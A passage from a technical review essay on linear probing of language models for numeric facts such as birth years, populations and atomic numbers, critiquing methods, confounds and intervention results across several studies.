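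The test also doesn't require the probe to order people within a century. A full century has about 3,500 people, or 9% of the dataset. If a probe placed them all in the right century but in random order, on average about half of them would be closer to a given date than the right person. The proximity error would be about 0.05, which is lower than any of the errors above.

In another test, the researchers held out all entities of one type. For historical figures, the error barely changed (0.164 to 0.168 in the 7B model). For songs, films and books, the error in the 70B model rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the rank order stayed good, apparently because the probe had shifted all the dates for a type, such as books, earlier or later.

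Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model uses such information by searching for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed it at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried. A time-related neuron can therefore affect an answer, but they tested only three famous works and no birth years.

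### Probing for the model's own answer

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied birth years and five other properties. For each property, they drew 1,000 entities from the most popular tenth in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked the model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the name, along with the model's answer. They then trained a probe to predict that answer from the hidden state.

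The model's own answer is a different target from the true birth year. Suppose a model outputs 1912 for somebody born in 1902. If a probe reads 1912 from the hidden state, its error is ten years against the true year and zero against the model's answer. A score against true values therefore depends partly on how accurate the model's facts are, whereas a score against the model's answers depends only on how well the hidden state at the name predicts the model's later output.

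The model's answers are the better probe target for studying how it produces them, but a probe can then score well by matching guesses. A model with no stored birth year will usually still give a year if asked, perhaps one that suits the name, and a probe that picks up the same cue from the name will match it. Heinzerling and Inui reduce this risk by using popular entities, but they don't describe filtering for correct answers.

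They used partial least squares (PLS), which finds its first direction as follows:

w₁ ∝ Σ (yₑ − ȳ)(xₑ − x̄)

Here xₑ is the hidden state for person e, yₑ is the year the model gives, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all people. The direction is weighted towards the hidden states of people with later years than average and away from those of people with earlier years, and years further from the average have a stronger effect. PLS then removes what this first component accounts for and repeats the search on the remainder. The prediction is a weighted sum of the hidden state's positions along these directions.

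The hidden states of Llama-2-13B have 5,120 entries, but a handful of components were enough:

| Property | Best R² | Components at the best R² | Components for 95% of the best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 |

For birth years, R² was 0.90 in Llama-2-7B, 0.89 in Mistral 7B and 0.75 in Falcon 7B.

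Principal component analysis (PCA) needs far more components than PLS. Heinzerling and Inui put the number at 50 to 100 in Gurnee and Tegmark's work, compared with 2 to 17 for PLS. PCA ignores the labels, so the directions it finds may have little to do with time. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the first several components mainly separated types of entity.

Even with few components, PLS could overfit 1,000 people, because it uses the labels to set all 5,120 weights in each direction. Heinzerling and Inui therefore repeated the fit with shuffled labels and with random vectors in place of the hidden states. Neither version could predict the answers. They also note that a ten-dimensional subspace might not be small, since other researchers estimate that the hidden states of various language models have only about 10 to 70 effective dimensions.

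Extreme dates could inflate the R² here as well. The colour scale on the plot of birth years runs from −3760 to 2468, and the entities with death years include the *Star Trek* character Spock (2263). If the average birth year is around 1900, one person born in −3760 adds as much to the variance as a thousand people each 179 years from the average. A probe can therefore raise its R² a lot by predicting such a year approximately.

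All these probes read hidden states at a single depth, 30% of the way through the network, which is about layer 12 of 40 in Llama-2-13B. Heinzerling and Inui chose this depth after a brief search in Llama-2-7B, where editing a hidden state changed the birth year in the model's output most consistently at 20% to 40% depth, on the last token of the name and the token after it. Their results therefore show that birth years are readable by 30% depth, but not where they first become readable.

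### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

The edits added a multiple of one PLS direction to the hidden state:

x → x + αu

The vector u is the direction of the edit and α is its strength. Heinzerling and Inui varied α in 80 steps across the range they had seen in the training data. They applied each edit at five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name. The table shows some of Llama-2-13B's answers for Karl Popper, with α scaled to run from −1 to 1.

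| α | Component 1 | Component 5 | Component 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 1929 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0 (no edit) | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 | 1902 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 | 1901 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 1906 |
| Rank correlation over all steps | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

The edits clearly affect the answer, and the later years mostly come in the right order. Component 5 gave the most consistent results, even though component 1 covaries most with the model's answers. So the direction that best predicts an answer isn't necessarily the best one for changing it.

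The size of the change is much less regular. At α = 0.1, the answer was still 1902 for all six components that Heinzerling and Inui list. Along component 5, it then jumped to 1929, 1957 and 1964, and later from 1968 to 2012. In the other direction, it stopped at about 1880. Over 100 people who were not in the training data, the rank correlation between edit strength and the stated birth year averaged 0.84, but this measures only order, so even a perfect score would not show that an edit can add a chosen number of years.

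It is also unclear what the direction represents. In the published version of the paper, Heinzerling and Inui report that edits along the birth-year directions changed the model's answer for when a person's career started as consistently as its answer for the birth year, with a correlation of 0.84 for both. This is partly expected, since people born later start work later. But it would also happen if the edit made the model place Popper in a later era and give a year that suits that era.

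### Who was born first?

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked whether models use the same kind of direction to compare two people. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and took 5,000 entities with birth years, death years or latitudes from Wikidata. They first asked the model for each value and discarded the entities it got wrong. With the best of ten prompts, the model correctly answered 72.3% of the birth-year questions, 67.0% of the death-year questions and 72.0% of the latitude questions. Latitudes only had to be right to the nearest degree.

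After this filter, the model's answer and the true birth year are the same for every person, so it no longer matters which one is used as the label. The filter also shows that the model can state the birth year of everyone in the experiment. A few answers may be lucky guesses, but an exact year is hard to guess from a name alone.

They built 5,000 questions from the remaining entities, such as "Was Cristiano born prior to Messi?" Although the model could output both years, it answered 75.6% of the birth-year comparisons correctly with the best prompt and 50.0% with the worst. The best result was 74.8% for death years and only 56.0% for latitudes, which is not far above chance.

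El-Shangiti and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of each name in the comparisons that the model answered correctly, and fitted a five-component PLS probe at each layer. R² exceeded 0.8 for all three properties, and also for birth years in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The paper does not describe a separate test set for these scores. If about 72% of 5,000 people passed the filter, about 3,600 people filled 10,000 places in the questions, so the average person appeared nearly three times. Even if the researchers held out some questions, the same people could have appeared in both the training and test questions. The probe by Heinzerling and Inui is therefore better evidence that birth years are readable for people the probe was not trained on.

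The interventions are more informative about depth. El-Shangiti and colleagues left the first person alone and edited the last token of the second name at one layer at a time:

h → h + αv / ‖v‖

where v is the first PLS direction. They then counted how many answers flipped between yes and no, and compared this with edits in a random direction.

| Model | Layers | Where edits changed birth-year comparisons |
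|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | Roughly the first half |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32 | Strongest near layer 11, no effect from about layer 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | Two similar peaks, near layers 3 and 12, no effect from about layer 16 |

In Llama-3, edits along the PLS direction flipped clearly more answers about birth and death years than random edits did. The difference was smaller for latitudes, possibly because the model was already close to guessing on those questions.

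Editing the name probably stops having an effect because attention has by then moved the information the model needs to later tokens. This explanation fits the account of Geva and colleagues. The early peak for Mistral also agrees with the range of 20% to 40% that Heinzerling and Inui found for Llama-2-7B.

A probe can still read a date at the name after this point. In Llama-2, Gurnee and Tegmark's probe scores stayed high through the second half of the network, whereas in the three models above, edits at the name no longer had any effect in that half. The comparison is indirect because the models differ, but it suggests that the layer with the best score may be a poor guide to where the model uses the year. AlQuabeh and colleagues found that the best layer for birth years was a late one, which may have a related explanation. They probed at the question mark, where the year is available only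 after attention has carried it there.

El-Shangiti and colleagues counted any change of answer as an effect, even though an edit that makes the second person seem younger should change the answer to "Was A born before B?" only from no to yes. The comparison with random edits shows that the direction affects the answers, but not that the model uses it as a scale from earlier to later. They also acknowledge that the outcome depends heavily on the strength of the edit, which they did not vary systematically.

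### What a name gives away

A reader who had never heard of Blanche of Castile or Carl Sagan, both in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, would still guess that Blanche lived much earlier. Testing a probe on held-out people does not remove these cues from the names. Gurnee and Tegmark started probing at layer 1, so their results include no layer-0 baseline.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the objection on the same 37,539 people with the same split. He replaced the hidden states with static word vectors, each a fixed list of 300 numbers summarising which words tend to appear near a given word in a large body of text. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of ridge regression. R² was between 0.42 and 0.57 for the year of death, depending on which vectors he used.

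So without a transformer, fixed associations of the words in a name explain up to about three quarters as much variance as Llama-2-7B did. The rest of Llama-2-7B's score requires something more, such as recognising which person the name refers to.

As a name-only control, word vectors can underestimate or overestimate how much the name itself reveals. A better method might extract more from the name, because averaging loses word order and the vector for "John" mixes together everyone of that name. For people with rare and famous names, the control also includes knowledge of the person. The vector for "Cleopatra", for example, comes largely from text about the queen.

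Barenholtz also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which gave 63% of the people a vector of their own. Each vector is trained to predict which other articles are connected to its article and which words appear around links to it. For the people who had one, the article vectors predicted the year of death as well as Llama-2-7B's hidden states did, although they have 300 entries and Llama's have 4,096.

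This challenge differs from the one about names. Even if the model has recognised the person, the probe may read the person's associations rather than a stored year. Someone whose name often appears near "telegraph" and "Bismarck" probably died in the late 19th or early 20th century. The article vectors don't fully separate the two possibilities, because the words around a link can include a date, which may leave traces of the year itself in the vector.

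*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a timeline to arise from associations alone. Words for times occur together at a rate that depends mainly on how far apart the times are. The paper proves that word-embedding models trained on text with this property will arrange historical time along a curved line, and finds the same shape in large language models. Linear probes can easily read dates from this curve. A model could therefore acquire an ordered direction for time without storing a year for each person, and a probe that reads this direction could also pass the test with a held-out century.

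A probe that recovers a person's birth year, and not just their era, should correctly order people who lived at about the same time. Barenholtz subtracted each century's average from both the true years and the predictions, then measured the remaining correlation. All the representations he tested, including the hidden states of Llama-2-7B, ordered people poorly within a century. Most of the transformer's advantage over word vectors came from putting people in the right century.

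These tests cover years of death in Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, so the question remains open for newer models. As Barenholtz notes, they also don't explain the intervention results. Static vectors can't explain why an edit at Popper's name changes the model's answer from 1902 to 1929. But the edit could have this effect by changing the model's representation of his era, and the irregular jumps in the answers fit that explanation at least as well as they fit a fine scale of years.

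Comparing two people's birth years also doesn't require exact years. In one example, El-Shangiti and colleagues ask whether Einstein was born before Newton. Their births are more than two centuries apart, so knowing each person's era is enough to answer. The researchers do not break down the results by the gap between the two birth years, which would show whether the edits also work for people born only a few years apart.

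The filter for correct answers has a similar limit. Passing it means Llama-3-8B-Instruct can produce the exact year by the end of the prompt, but the probe at the name could still be picking up only the era while the model recovers the exact year in some other form. A cleaner test would randomly assign birth dates to invented people, as in synthetic biographies, so that neither the name nor the era reveals the year.

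## Populations and areas: correlated facts and distracting numbers

Places with more land usually have more people, so a probe for area can do fairly well by reading population. Its score alone won't show this. Probes for facts about people have the same problem, because a person's birth year nearly determines the year they started work. This correlation may be why Heinzerling and Inui's edits to birth years also changed career starts.

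*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often probes mix up such pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 3B and 32B. It also tests what happens when the prompt contains numbers about other people or places.

### Testing a probe on the wrong attribute

For each attribute, Takagi and colleagues fitted PLS probes on the same 1,000 training examples that Heinzerling and Inui used. They collected new test entities from Wikidata: 402 people with a birth year, death year and year they started work, and 777 places with an area, population, elevation, latitude and longitude.

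Their main measure is the rank correlation. Since it depends only on order, they could compare the output of an area probe with numbers of inhabitants, even though the units differ. In larger samples from Wikidata, the attributes themselves correlate as follows:

| Pair of attributes | Rank correlation | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year and start of work | 0.980 | 8,094 |
| Birth year and death year | 0.964 | 12,578 |
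| Death year and start of work | 0.849 | 3,936 |
| Area and population | 0.574 | 9,722 |
| Population and latitude | −0.286 | 9,997 |
| Elevation and population | −0.093 | 5,587 |

They applied every probe to questions about every attribute. For example, they ran questions like "What is the population of Texas?" through the model, applied the area probe to the hidden state at the end, and checked whether its outputs ranked the places by population. The resulting correlations roughly followed the natural ones between the attributes, but some were stronger. In one case, the probe for the start of work ranked birth years better than the birth-year probe did.

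Takagi and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate real correlations. Another possible explanation is that a model represents the size of whatever number it is about to give along one common direction, so an area probe would pick up population when the question asks for population. The correlation could then exceed 0.574 even if the model accurately represents how area and population are related.

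### Partial correlation

To separate two correlated attributes, we can ask whether a probe for area still ranks larger places higher among places with the same population. Partial correlation estimates this without needing places that match exactly. For predictions p, an attribute a and a second attribute b, it is

r(p, a | b) = [r(p, a) − r(p, b) · r(a, b)] / √[(1 − r(p, b)²)(1 − r(a, b)²)]

The numerator subtracts the correlation that p and a would have if b were their only connection. The denominator rescales the remainder so that it can still range from −1 to 1.

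Suppose an area probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.50 with area and 0.80 with population, and area and population have a correlation of 0.60. Then

r(p, area | population) = (0.50 − 0.80 × 0.60) / √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04

r(p, population | area) = (0.80 − 0.50 × 0.60) / √(0.75 × 0.64) = 0.50 / 0.69 ≈ 0.72

The correlation of 0.50 with area looked respectable, but almost all of it came from population.

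Takagi and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean a probe's correlation with its own attribute after controlling for the other attribute, and "contamination" to mean its correlation with the other attribute after controlling for its own.

When the prompts are questions, fidelity and contamination use different hidden states. For an area probe, fidelity comes from questions about area and contamination comes from questions about population. High contamination therefore shows that the area direction also tracks population when the model is asked about population, but it doesn't directly show that the probe reads population when the question is about area. When the prompt contains only a name, both measures use the same hidden state, so this ambiguity disappears.

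### Fidelity and contamination by layer

For birth year and start of work in Llama 3.1 8B, the apparent correlation, before controlling for anything, rose quickly up to about layer 10 of 32 and then levelled off. This is the familiar shape from earlier probing work, but here it comes from scoring a probe for one attribute on the other. Fidelity and contamination show how much the probes differ:

| Probe | Controlling for | Fidelity | Contamination |
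|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Start of work | Peak above 0.3 | Below 0.2 |
| Start of work | Birth year | Below 0.2 | Above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | Below 0.6 | Above 0.4 |

The birth-year probe's fidelity of 0.3 is fairly close to what a clean probe could achieve, because birth year has a correlation of 0.98 with the start of work, and little can remain after controlling for it. A probe that read only birth years, and had a correlation of 0.9 with them, would have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 with the start of work. Its fidelity would be just 0.38. The contamination of the start-of-work probe, above 0.4, is also about what we would expect if it simply read birth years.

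Population has a correlation of 0.574 with area, so by the same calculation, a clean probe with an overall correlation of 0.8 would have a fidelity of 0.74. The population probe is again close to this, but the area probe falls short.

Qwen2.5-32B showed the same asymmetry with less contamination, and the other two models showed broadly similar patterns. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store common facts more strongly, so less common ones get mixed up with related facts. This is plausible, since birth years and populations appear in text far more often than career starts and areas, but they did not measure how often each fact appears in the training data.

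The contamination could also be in the model's estimate rather than in the probe. If a model can't recall when somebody started work, it can add about twenty years to their birth year. A probe could read this estimate perfectly and still look contaminated, because Takagi and colleagues compare its output with Wikidata, not with the model's own answers.

### Asking for the attribute or giving only the name

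Takagi and colleagues compared questions such as "What is the area of Texas?" with prompts that contained only "Texas". The table gives the average absolute rank correlations.

| Model | Own attribute, question | Own attribute, name only | Other attributes, question | Other attributes, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.818 | 0.736 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.807 | 0.736 | 0.291 | 0.196 |
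| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.731 | 0.674 | 0.196 | 0.178 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.766 | 0.728 | 0.207 | 0.190 |

Most of the correlation is already present when the prompt gives only the name. Adding a question about the probe's own attribute raised it by 0.04 to 0.08. Takagi and colleagues describe this as sharpening the probe's focus, but in Llama 3.1 70B the question raised the correlation more for probes on other attributes (0.095) than for the probe on the attribute it asked about (0.071).

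The comparison also changes which token is probed. Takagi and colleagues took the hidden state at the final token of each prompt, which is the question mark for a question and the end of the name otherwise. Gurnee and Tegmark always probed at the end of the name, and found that asking for the date before the name made little or no difference. The gain here may therefore come from probing at the question mark, after attention has moved the requested attribute there.

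### A common direction for large and small

Some of the cross-attribute tests pair people with places. A question about the population of Texas involves no birth year, so any correlation found with a probe trained on birth years must come from something more general. Takagi and colleagues report moderate correlations for some of these pairs in the Llama models, though the pattern varies across models.

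Minegishi, Takagi and colleagues (2025) tested this idea more directly in an earlier Japanese paper, whose title translates as *Analysis and Application of Scaling Vectors Shared across Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They left out one attribute at a time, trained a PLS probe on the others at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, and checked whether it could order the values of the missing attribute. It could for birth years, death years and areas. They concluded that the model has a shared direction for numerical size, which they call a scaling vector.

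The evidence from years is weak because the training data for the birth-year test still contained death years and career starts. The result for area is more interesting, but the paper names only eight of its nine attributes. If the ninth is population, the probe may have ordered areas by population. Latitude and longitude did not share the direction.

Similarly, when a probe for one attribute could also order values of another well, editing the hidden states along the first attribute's direction tended to change the model's answers about the second. Minegishi and colleagues found the strongest links between birth and death years, and an edit that changed a person's era would also shift both. In the later paper, Takagi and colleagues did not find a single subspace that represents every kind of number.

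### Examples that pull the answer

In their second experiment, Takagi and colleagues placed question-and-answer pairs about other entities before the real question. In their printed example, the pairs give areas between 120 and 135 for Anaheim, Saanen, Yazd and Gdynia, and the real question is about the area of Sapporo.

They ran 1,000 questions for each of six attributes (birth year, death year, start of work, area, elevation and population) and calculated the partial rank correlation between the model's answer and the average of the example answers, controlling for the true answer. This correlation rose steadily with the number of examples in all four models and was higher in the smaller ones. Example order and prompt layout made no systematic difference. A wider mix of example values in each prompt weakened the correlation slightly.

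The correlation could be high even if the examples shifted every answer by only 2%. The examples are also arguably relevant. They show the expected unit and format, and for a model that can't recall Sapporo's area, four areas of about 130 are some evidence of the kind of answer the questioner expects.

To look for the shift inside the models, Takagi and colleagues used prompts with eight examples and applied their probes at the final question mark. The probes' outputs also correlated with the average of the examples. In the Llama models, this correlation rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle of the network around layer 20, and then declined. In the Qwen models, it first fell, then rose slowly, with a second peak late in the network. Capturing this effect took far fewer PLS components than reading an attribute.

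The probes' outputs also correlated with the models' answers, but less strongly than with the examples, and the difference grew with model size. Takagi and colleagues take this to mean that larger models retrieve the stored value more robustly, even though the examples disturb their hidden states too.

However, the shift that the probes detected may not be a change in the recalled value. If the model writes both the recalled area and a running summary of the example areas along the same direction, a probe measures only their sum. A large model could keep the recalled value intact in another part of the hidden state and use it to answer. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an intervention, such as removing the shift at the question mark and checking whether the answer recovers. Takagi and colleagues did not try this.

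### Numbers from a slot machine

Studies of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, avoid the problem of informative examples. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) put sentences such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before 40 questions, such as how much a pelican weighs. They asked each question 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the answers changed by more than 20% on average.

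By this standard, the sentence affected 67.5% of questions in Llama-3.2-1B, 29.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8% in GPT-4o. The lowest figure was 5.0%, for the reasoning model Qwen3-235B. That is two questions out of 40, the number expected by chance at a 5% significance level.

The decline with model size agrees with Takagi and colleagues' findings. But Huang and colleagues deliberately chose questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know, so their results concern guesses rather than recalled facts. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) cites earlier behavioural work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. An anchor should then shift a model's answer less for a well-known population than for an obscure one.

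It isn't clear whether reasoning protects a model from distracting numbers. The reasoning models tested by Huang and colleagues did well, but they also differ from the other models in other ways. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that more deliberation did not reduce anchoring. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring slightly on all five test questions, though the average effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

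The two anchoring papers also report results by depth. Huang and colleagues tested ten questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a restoration method like that of Meng and colleagues. They found that the hidden states at the anchor's tokens mattered only before the middle layers. This fits the peak that Takagi and colleagues found at the question mark, since information about the number must move to later tokens before it can affect the end of the prompt.

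Owusu and colleagues turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options and compared each anchor with a string of X's of the same token length. A high anchor raised the average answer by 13% of the range of options in Qwen2.5-7B and by 4% in Llama-3.1-8B. They then estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to the effect. In Llama, the contributions were concentrated in earlier layers and dropped sharply after the middle, while in Qwen they were mostly in the middle and late layers.

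Takagi and colleagues also found a late peak in Qwen but not in Llama, using different prompts and a different method. However, in the multiple-choice version, the anchor is one of the nine options, so the model may be more likely to choose it simply because it appeared earlier, even if the model's estimate of the quantity hasn't changed.

### Which number a rising curve belongs to

A correlated attribute can make a value appear to emerge far too early. Suppose the invented area probe from above sits at layer 8, and two more probes at deeper layers give these results, again with a correlation of 0.60 between area and population:

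| Layer | Correlation with area | Correlation with population | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

If we use the ordinary correlation as the score, area emerges at layer 8, because 0.50 is more than 90% of 0.55. It emerges only at layer 16 if we use fidelity, because the early rise in correlation comes from population.

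Researchers can therefore avoid some mistakes by plotting fidelity as well as the raw score, but they need to know which attribute to control for. The formula handles one attribute at a time, and Takagi and colleagues note that their method doesn't scale to several. For populations, fame is an obvious candidate, because people write more about large cities than small ones. Static word vectors also contain some information about population. Barenholtz cites work from 2015 and 2017 that predicted the populations of countries and cities from them.

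*Beyond Decodability* (2026) discusses conditional probing, a more flexible control that gives the probe the control variable alongside the hidden state. A researcher could therefore supply area, country and a measure of fame together. The method is still correlational, however, and can control only for what the researcher has measured.

Controlling for another attribute also does not rule out a general direction for size. To check for one, researchers can apply the probe to questions about unrelated attributes, as Takagi and colleagues did. If a birth-year probe also orders elevations from a certain layer onwards, the rise in its performance at that layer is not specific to birth years.

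Stated examples are easier to deal with. Takagi and colleagues varied the examples from prompt to prompt, so the probe's output could follow them. If every prompt contains the same examples, they may shift all the readings by the same amount, but that cannot make the readings correlate with the true values.

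## Atomic numbers: when a probe can read them and when the model can say them

An element's atomic number is the number of protons in its nucleus. It suits a probing experiment better than a population does, because it never changes and no two elements share it. But only 118 elements are known, which leaves very few examples for training a probe.

In *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, Lei and Cooper (2025) probed Llama models for the atomic numbers of the first 50 elements. The probes could read the numbers in the middle layers, but the output layer did not favour the right number until much later in the network.

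### Fifty elements in eleven sentences

Lei and Cooper used only the first 50 elements, up to tin, because the 7B Llama model sometimes got facts about heavier elements wrong. For each attribute they wrote 11 unfinished sentences, such as "The atomic number of Al is" and "Al's atomic number is", which gave 550 prompts per attribute. The numerical attributes were atomic number, atomic mass, electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts shared electrons), period (the element's row in the periodic table, here 1 to 5) and group (its column, 1 to 18).

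They ran the prompts through Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, took the hidden state at the final prompt token, and fitted a linear support vector regression at each layer. Like ridge regression, this method predicts w · h + b and penalises large weights, but it ignores errors below a small tolerance and penalises the rest in proportion to their size instead of squaring them. They scored the probes with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

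R² for the numerical attributes was high in the middle layers, and sometimes higher there than at the end of the network. In maps of the 70B model's hidden states, prompts are grouped by wording in the first layer, but by layer 50 of 80, the 11 prompts for each element form a tight cluster despite their different wording.

The scores never reached 1. Lei and Cooper (2025) argue in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, an earlier version of the same study, that a perfect score is impossible. They used the output layer to estimate the last hidden state for each number from 1 to 50, and a linear regression on these estimates reached an R² of 0.98. But this is not a firm limit, because an ordinary regression with thousands of weights could fit all 50 numbers exactly. The 0.98 probably depends on how they fitted their regression. The argument also applies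 only to the last layer, since hidden states in the middle layers don't have to resemble output tokens.

### Were the test elements new to the probe?

Lei and Cooper describe the split only as five-fold cross-validation. They don't say whether each fold held out whole elements or just some of the prompts, which matters a great deal with so few elements.

A random split of the 550 prompts would put about nine of each element's 11 prompts in the training set, so the probe would have trained on practically every test element. It could identify magnesium by its cluster and return the 12 it had learned for that cluster. With thousands of weights and only 50 clusters, it could do this equally well if magnesium were labelled 37 and tin 4.

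In that case, R² would show only that the hidden state identifies the element. The emergence depth would be the depth at which attention has brought the symbol "Mg" to the end of the prompt, and it would not show when the model retrieves the number 12.

Holding out whole elements is a much better test. The probe would then train on about 40 elements and have to place magnesium, for example, between sodium and aluminium without having trained on it. The 440 training prompts would still contain only 40 different atomic numbers, so the probe would have to rely partly on the geometry of the hidden states to get this right.

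Lei and Cooper's results suggest that they held out whole elements, at least when they trained classifiers. In the middle layers, a linear classifier identified the correct period for only about 70% of test prompts and the correct group for about 60%. If the training set had contained other prompts for the same elements, the tight clusters should have made both tasks almost trivial. But a strong penalty on large weights could also explain the low scores, especially if hidden states are smaller in the middle layers than at the end.

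Shuffling the atomic numbers would show whether the probe is memorising elements, provided that all 11 prompts for an element get the same wrong number. A probe that still scored well would have to be memorising them. Lei and Cooper plot a random baseline, but if it shuffles labels prompt by prompt, the probe would score poorly whether or not test elements had leaked into the training set.

### Close to the right number, or exactly right

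Period and group are both numbers and categories, so they can be predicted from the same hidden states with both a regression and a classifier. The classifiers improved with depth, from about 70% to nearly 100% for period and from about 60% to nearly 100% for group. For broad categories that aren't numbers, such as metal or non-metal, the middle layers did about as well as the last layers or better. At layer 40 of the 70B model, most of the classifier's wrong predictions were neighbouring classes.

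Lei and Cooper conclude that the middle layers hold numbers on a continuous scale, and that later layers sharpen the boundaries between one value and the next. This is plausible, but the probe for period might be reading a different scale from the one they have in mind. Periods rise with atomic number, and across these 50 elements the best straight line is

period ≈ 1.75 + 0.0757 × atomic number

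This line explains 89% of the variance in period. If we round its predictions and count anything above 5 as 5, it gives the right period for 42 of the 50 elements. Its mistakes are mostly near the start or end of a period. For example, it gives 3.2 for potassium (element 19), the first element of period 4. So a probe that read only a slightly noisy atomic number would have a high R² for period, and most of its classification errors would be off by one period. Area and population have the same problem.

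Group is a cleaner test because it starts again at 1 with every new row, and its correlation with atomic number across the 50 elements is only about −0.04. A probe that predicts the group of unseen elements well must be using something other than the order of the elements.

Rounding also shows why a good regression can coexist with poor classification. The numbers from 1 to 50 have a standard deviation of 14.4, so any R² implies a typical error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, we can also work out how often a prediction rounds to the right atomic number:

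| R² | Root-mean-square error | Predictions that round to the right number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 2.0 | 19% |
| 0.999 | 0.46 | 73% |

Even at the supposed R² ceiling of 0.98, about four in five predictions would be wrong after rounding. To give magnesium's atomic number, the model has to output exactly "12", which takes far more precision than a high R² requires.

The classifiers may also be at a disadvantage. If the hidden states lie roughly along a line from period 1 to period 5, no single cut separates period 3 from the periods on both sides. A linear classifier that compares each class with all the others will do poorly on classes in the middle, while a regression can easily fit the line.

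Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did similarly well in the regressions for group, but the classifier's accuracy was below 40% for Llama 2 and above 80% for Llama 3.1. Lei and Cooper suspect that tokenisation is the reason, because Llama 2 splits numbers into one-digit tokens. Of the 50 elements, 32 are in group 1 or groups 10 to 18, whose numbers all begin with 1. If the hidden state encodes only the first digit of the answer, the classifier can't use it to tell these groups apart.

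### Questions, other attributes and bare symbols

So far the prompts have been unfinished sentences, which the model can complete with the number straight away. Lei and Cooper also wrote 11 questions for each attribute, such as "What is the atomic number of Al?" The answer to a question often begins with a word like "The", so the model doesn't have to produce the number right after the question mark.

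They subtracted the R² for questions from the R² for unfinished sentences, and tracked the difference from 60% of the way through the network to the end. The difference grew with depth in most cases, and the trend was statistically significant in 12 of 15 combinations of model and attribute. The median Mann–Kendall τ was 0.55, which means that the difference was larger at the deeper layer in about 78% of all pairs of layers. The tests may overstate significance, because each layer adds to the one before and neighbouring scores are therefore far from independent. The difference grew more slowly in the larger models.

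The drop in the probe's score at the question mark mainly shows that the last layers at any position are used to predict the next token. It doesn't mean the number is lost, because once the model has written "The atomic number of Al is", attention at the new final token can fetch the information again from earlier positions.

In another test, Lei and Cooper asked for one attribute and probed for a different one. In the clearest case, from their earlier version, prompts asked for the atomic number and the probe predicted the group. Compared with prompts that asked for the group, R² was about the same in the early and middle layers and much lower in the later ones. Group and atomic number barely correlate, so the probe couldn't have predicted the group just by rescaling the atomic number. But it could still have identified the element if the same elements appeared in its training data.

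The later version extends this to six pairs of attributes and adds hidden states from the element's own token, before the prompt mentions any attribute. The ranking changes with depth:

| Depth | Which hidden states gave the best R² |
|---|---|
| Early layers | The element's own token, with no attribute mentioned |
| Around 50% | Prompts for a different attribute beat the element's own token |
| Beyond 60% | Prompts for the same attribute, then the element's own token, then prompts for a different attribute |

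The early advantage of the element's own token fits Geva and colleagues' account, so an emergence depth measured at the final token would place the model's recall of the fact too late.

The result at 50% depth surprised Lei and Cooper, who suggest that related attributes interact strongly there. As further evidence, they fitted linear maps from the hidden states for one attribute to those for another, and these maps worked better in the middle layers than in later ones.

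A simpler explanation may be that the symbols for helium, beryllium, arsenic and indium (He, Be, As and In) are also common English words. In a prompt that starts "In's atomic number is", the hidden state at "In" can't depend on the words that follow, so little at that point indicates that "In" means indium. By the end of the prompt, any chemical attribute will have made this clear, even if it isn't the one the probe reads. Repeating the experiment with full names such as "indium" would test this.

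### Rebuilding an element from a spiral

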